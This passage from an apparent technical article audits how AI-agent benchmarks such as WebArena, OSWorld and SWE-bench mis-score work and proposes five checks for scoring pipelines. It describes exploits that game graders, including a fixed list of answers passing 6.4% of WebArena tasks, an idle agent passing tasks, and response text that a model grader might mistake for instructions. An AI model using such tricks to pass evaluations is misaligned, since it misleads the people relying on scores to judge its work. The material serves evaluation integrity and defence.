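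Rescoring existing work is another way to measure inflation. Zhu and colleagues did this for KernelBench, which tests whether models can write programs for graphics processors. They ran programs from an earlier study through harder tests and found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31%. They also repaired CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had helped build. One of its checks made the same mistake as "contains" matching by searching a log for a certain command without verifying that the command had run. This check overstated agents' success by 32.5%.

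Neither audit did the same for mixed answers. That would mean regrading responses that contained a second candidate answer and that a model grader had accepted for a published score.

### Repairs and rescored results

WebArena's scorer also rejects correct work. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review rejected GPT-5.5 runs in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, which used a 165-task version of the benchmark and tested the model in four settings. The reviewers overturned 9 to 14 rejections in each setting, which raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Typically, the scorer had rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format or missed a successful change to a website.

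These errors also distorted a comparison. With one setup, the agent appeared to pass 43 tasks when allowed 25 actions, down from 49 when allowed 15. After the review, the totals were 57 and 58, so scoring errors caused almost all of the apparent decline.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise a score. Zhu and colleagues, in contrast, found an overestimate. Neither study measured both kinds of error on the same runs, and it is unclear whether a typical WebArena score is too high or too low.

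Developers have repaired WebArena's answer matching in opposite ways. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-operating agent, replaced the string checks with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 graders, both to stop extra text from passing unnoticed and to accept harmless differences in wording. Extra text is probably the bigger problem, because 176 WebArena tasks only require the response to include certain text, while 45 require an exact match. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that all five graders share, and the developers were scoring their own agent.

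After an audit of all 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark, the software company ServiceNow released a revision, *WebArena Verified*, that removed the model grader. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the agent submits its answer in a specified format, and software checks for an exact match, with allowances for the type of data. On one baseline agent, the revision reduced false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) by about 11%. Exact comparison should also reject a list with extra items, but the 11% doesn't measure that.

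XLANG, the group behind the desktop computer task benchmark OSWorld, also found that the benchmark's reference answers were too narrow. In one task, the agent had to join two tables, but the instructions didn't cover the header rows. XLANG concluded that any valid way of joining the tables should get full points.

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair the flaws and then ran BenchJack again. On WebArena, the first repair included a limit on answer length, but a single fixed answer listing many common short answers still passed 52 of the 812 tasks, or 6.4%. This is the clearest measurement in either audit of how often a list of answers can pass, although the list was scored by string matching and not by a model grader. Within three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit on WebArena or OSWorld. Repairs were much less effective where the agent and the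 scorer shared an environment. On SWE-bench Verified, a new exploit still passed 80% of the tasks after the first repair. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the repaired scorers rejected more correct work than before.

### Five checks for a scoring pipeline

The audits and repairs suggest five checks for benchmark builders. The checks catch different flaws, and most can cause new false negatives.

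If a grader extracts the final answer before comparing it with the reference, a response can't earn the point by mentioning the right answer elsewhere. Wang and colleagues recommend that model graders assess extracted claims instead of everything the agent wrote, and ServiceNow's separate answer field isolates the answer without another model. An agent can still write "Madrid or Barcelona" in that field, so the grader needs a rule for multiple answers. A correct response can also fail if the examinee puts its answer in the wrong place or the extractor copies the wrong part. The 11% reduction on WebArena came from all of ServiceNow's changes together. Only Yu and colleagues' experiment with image questions tested one part of this check separately. It found that hiding the reference from the extractor helped by a few points at most.

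Separating the response from the grader's instructions protects against text that the grader might mistake for an instruction. WebArena's software originally pasted the response into the prompt without marking where it began or ended. The repaired version puts the response between tags, removes any closing tags inside it, and requires the grader to give its verdict on a labelled line. It also limits the response to 2 kilobytes, so a long response could lose its point if the answer comes at the end. Wang and colleagues also recommend removing text that looks like an instruction, but this could damage a correct answer that consists of code or commands. They didn't measure the effect of these changes separately. The changes also do little about mixed answers, because an answer such as a list of cities contains no instructions to remove or isolate.

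A rule-based check alongside the model grader can catch cases where the grader accepts an answer that isn't in the response. For the trip to Logan airport, a search would have shown that "63" appeared nowhere in the response. But a search for the reference text would accept every list that includes the right answer, just as a lenient grader would. Exact match would flag those lists, but it would also flag every correct paraphrase, so a person should review the disagreements before anyone changes a grade. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, compared its rules with a model grader and found 99.87% agreement. It now uses the rules for nearly everything and the model grader for two subjective goals. This agreement is weak evidence about mixed answers if the agents rarely gave any.

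Running an examinee that returns nothing costs very little and reveals tasks that anyone can pass. It exposed the 38% on τ-bench, and on WebArena an idle agent passes about 4.4% of the tasks. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a WebArena task in which the agent had to subscribe to certain forums, but no forum met the conditions. The scorer checked only that there were no new subscriptions. The check itself doesn't reject any correct response, but the repairs that follow from it can:

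- In the repaired OSWorld, an agent gets credit for declaring a task impossible only after at least three other actions. This penalizes an agent that recognizes the problem immediately, and BenchJack still passed 29 of the 369 tasks by waiting first.
- According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent must now report a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied". An idle agent should therefore fail, but an agent that correctly refuses could also fail if it reports the wrong status.

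Submitting empty answers also shows whether failed attempts stay in the average. Wang and colleagues warn against silently dropping them. Inspect leaves out questions for which it can't find a grade, so testers who use it should report how many it left out.

The fifth check is the only one that tests mixed answers directly. The builder writes responses that must fail and runs them through the whole pipeline. These should include a right answer next to a wrong one, a right answer that the examinee later withdraws, and a negated right answer ("It is not Madrid"). Both checklists call for tests like these. Such tests can reveal a lot about string matching, as the list that passed 52 WebArena tasks shows, but neither audit measured how often a model grader accepts mixed answers. Showing that the acceptance rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials for each kind of response, as calculated earlier.

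The set should also contain similar responses that must pass, such as the long correct answer about Madrid that also mentions Barcelona. Otherwise a grader that rejects every response that names two cities would get a perfect score.
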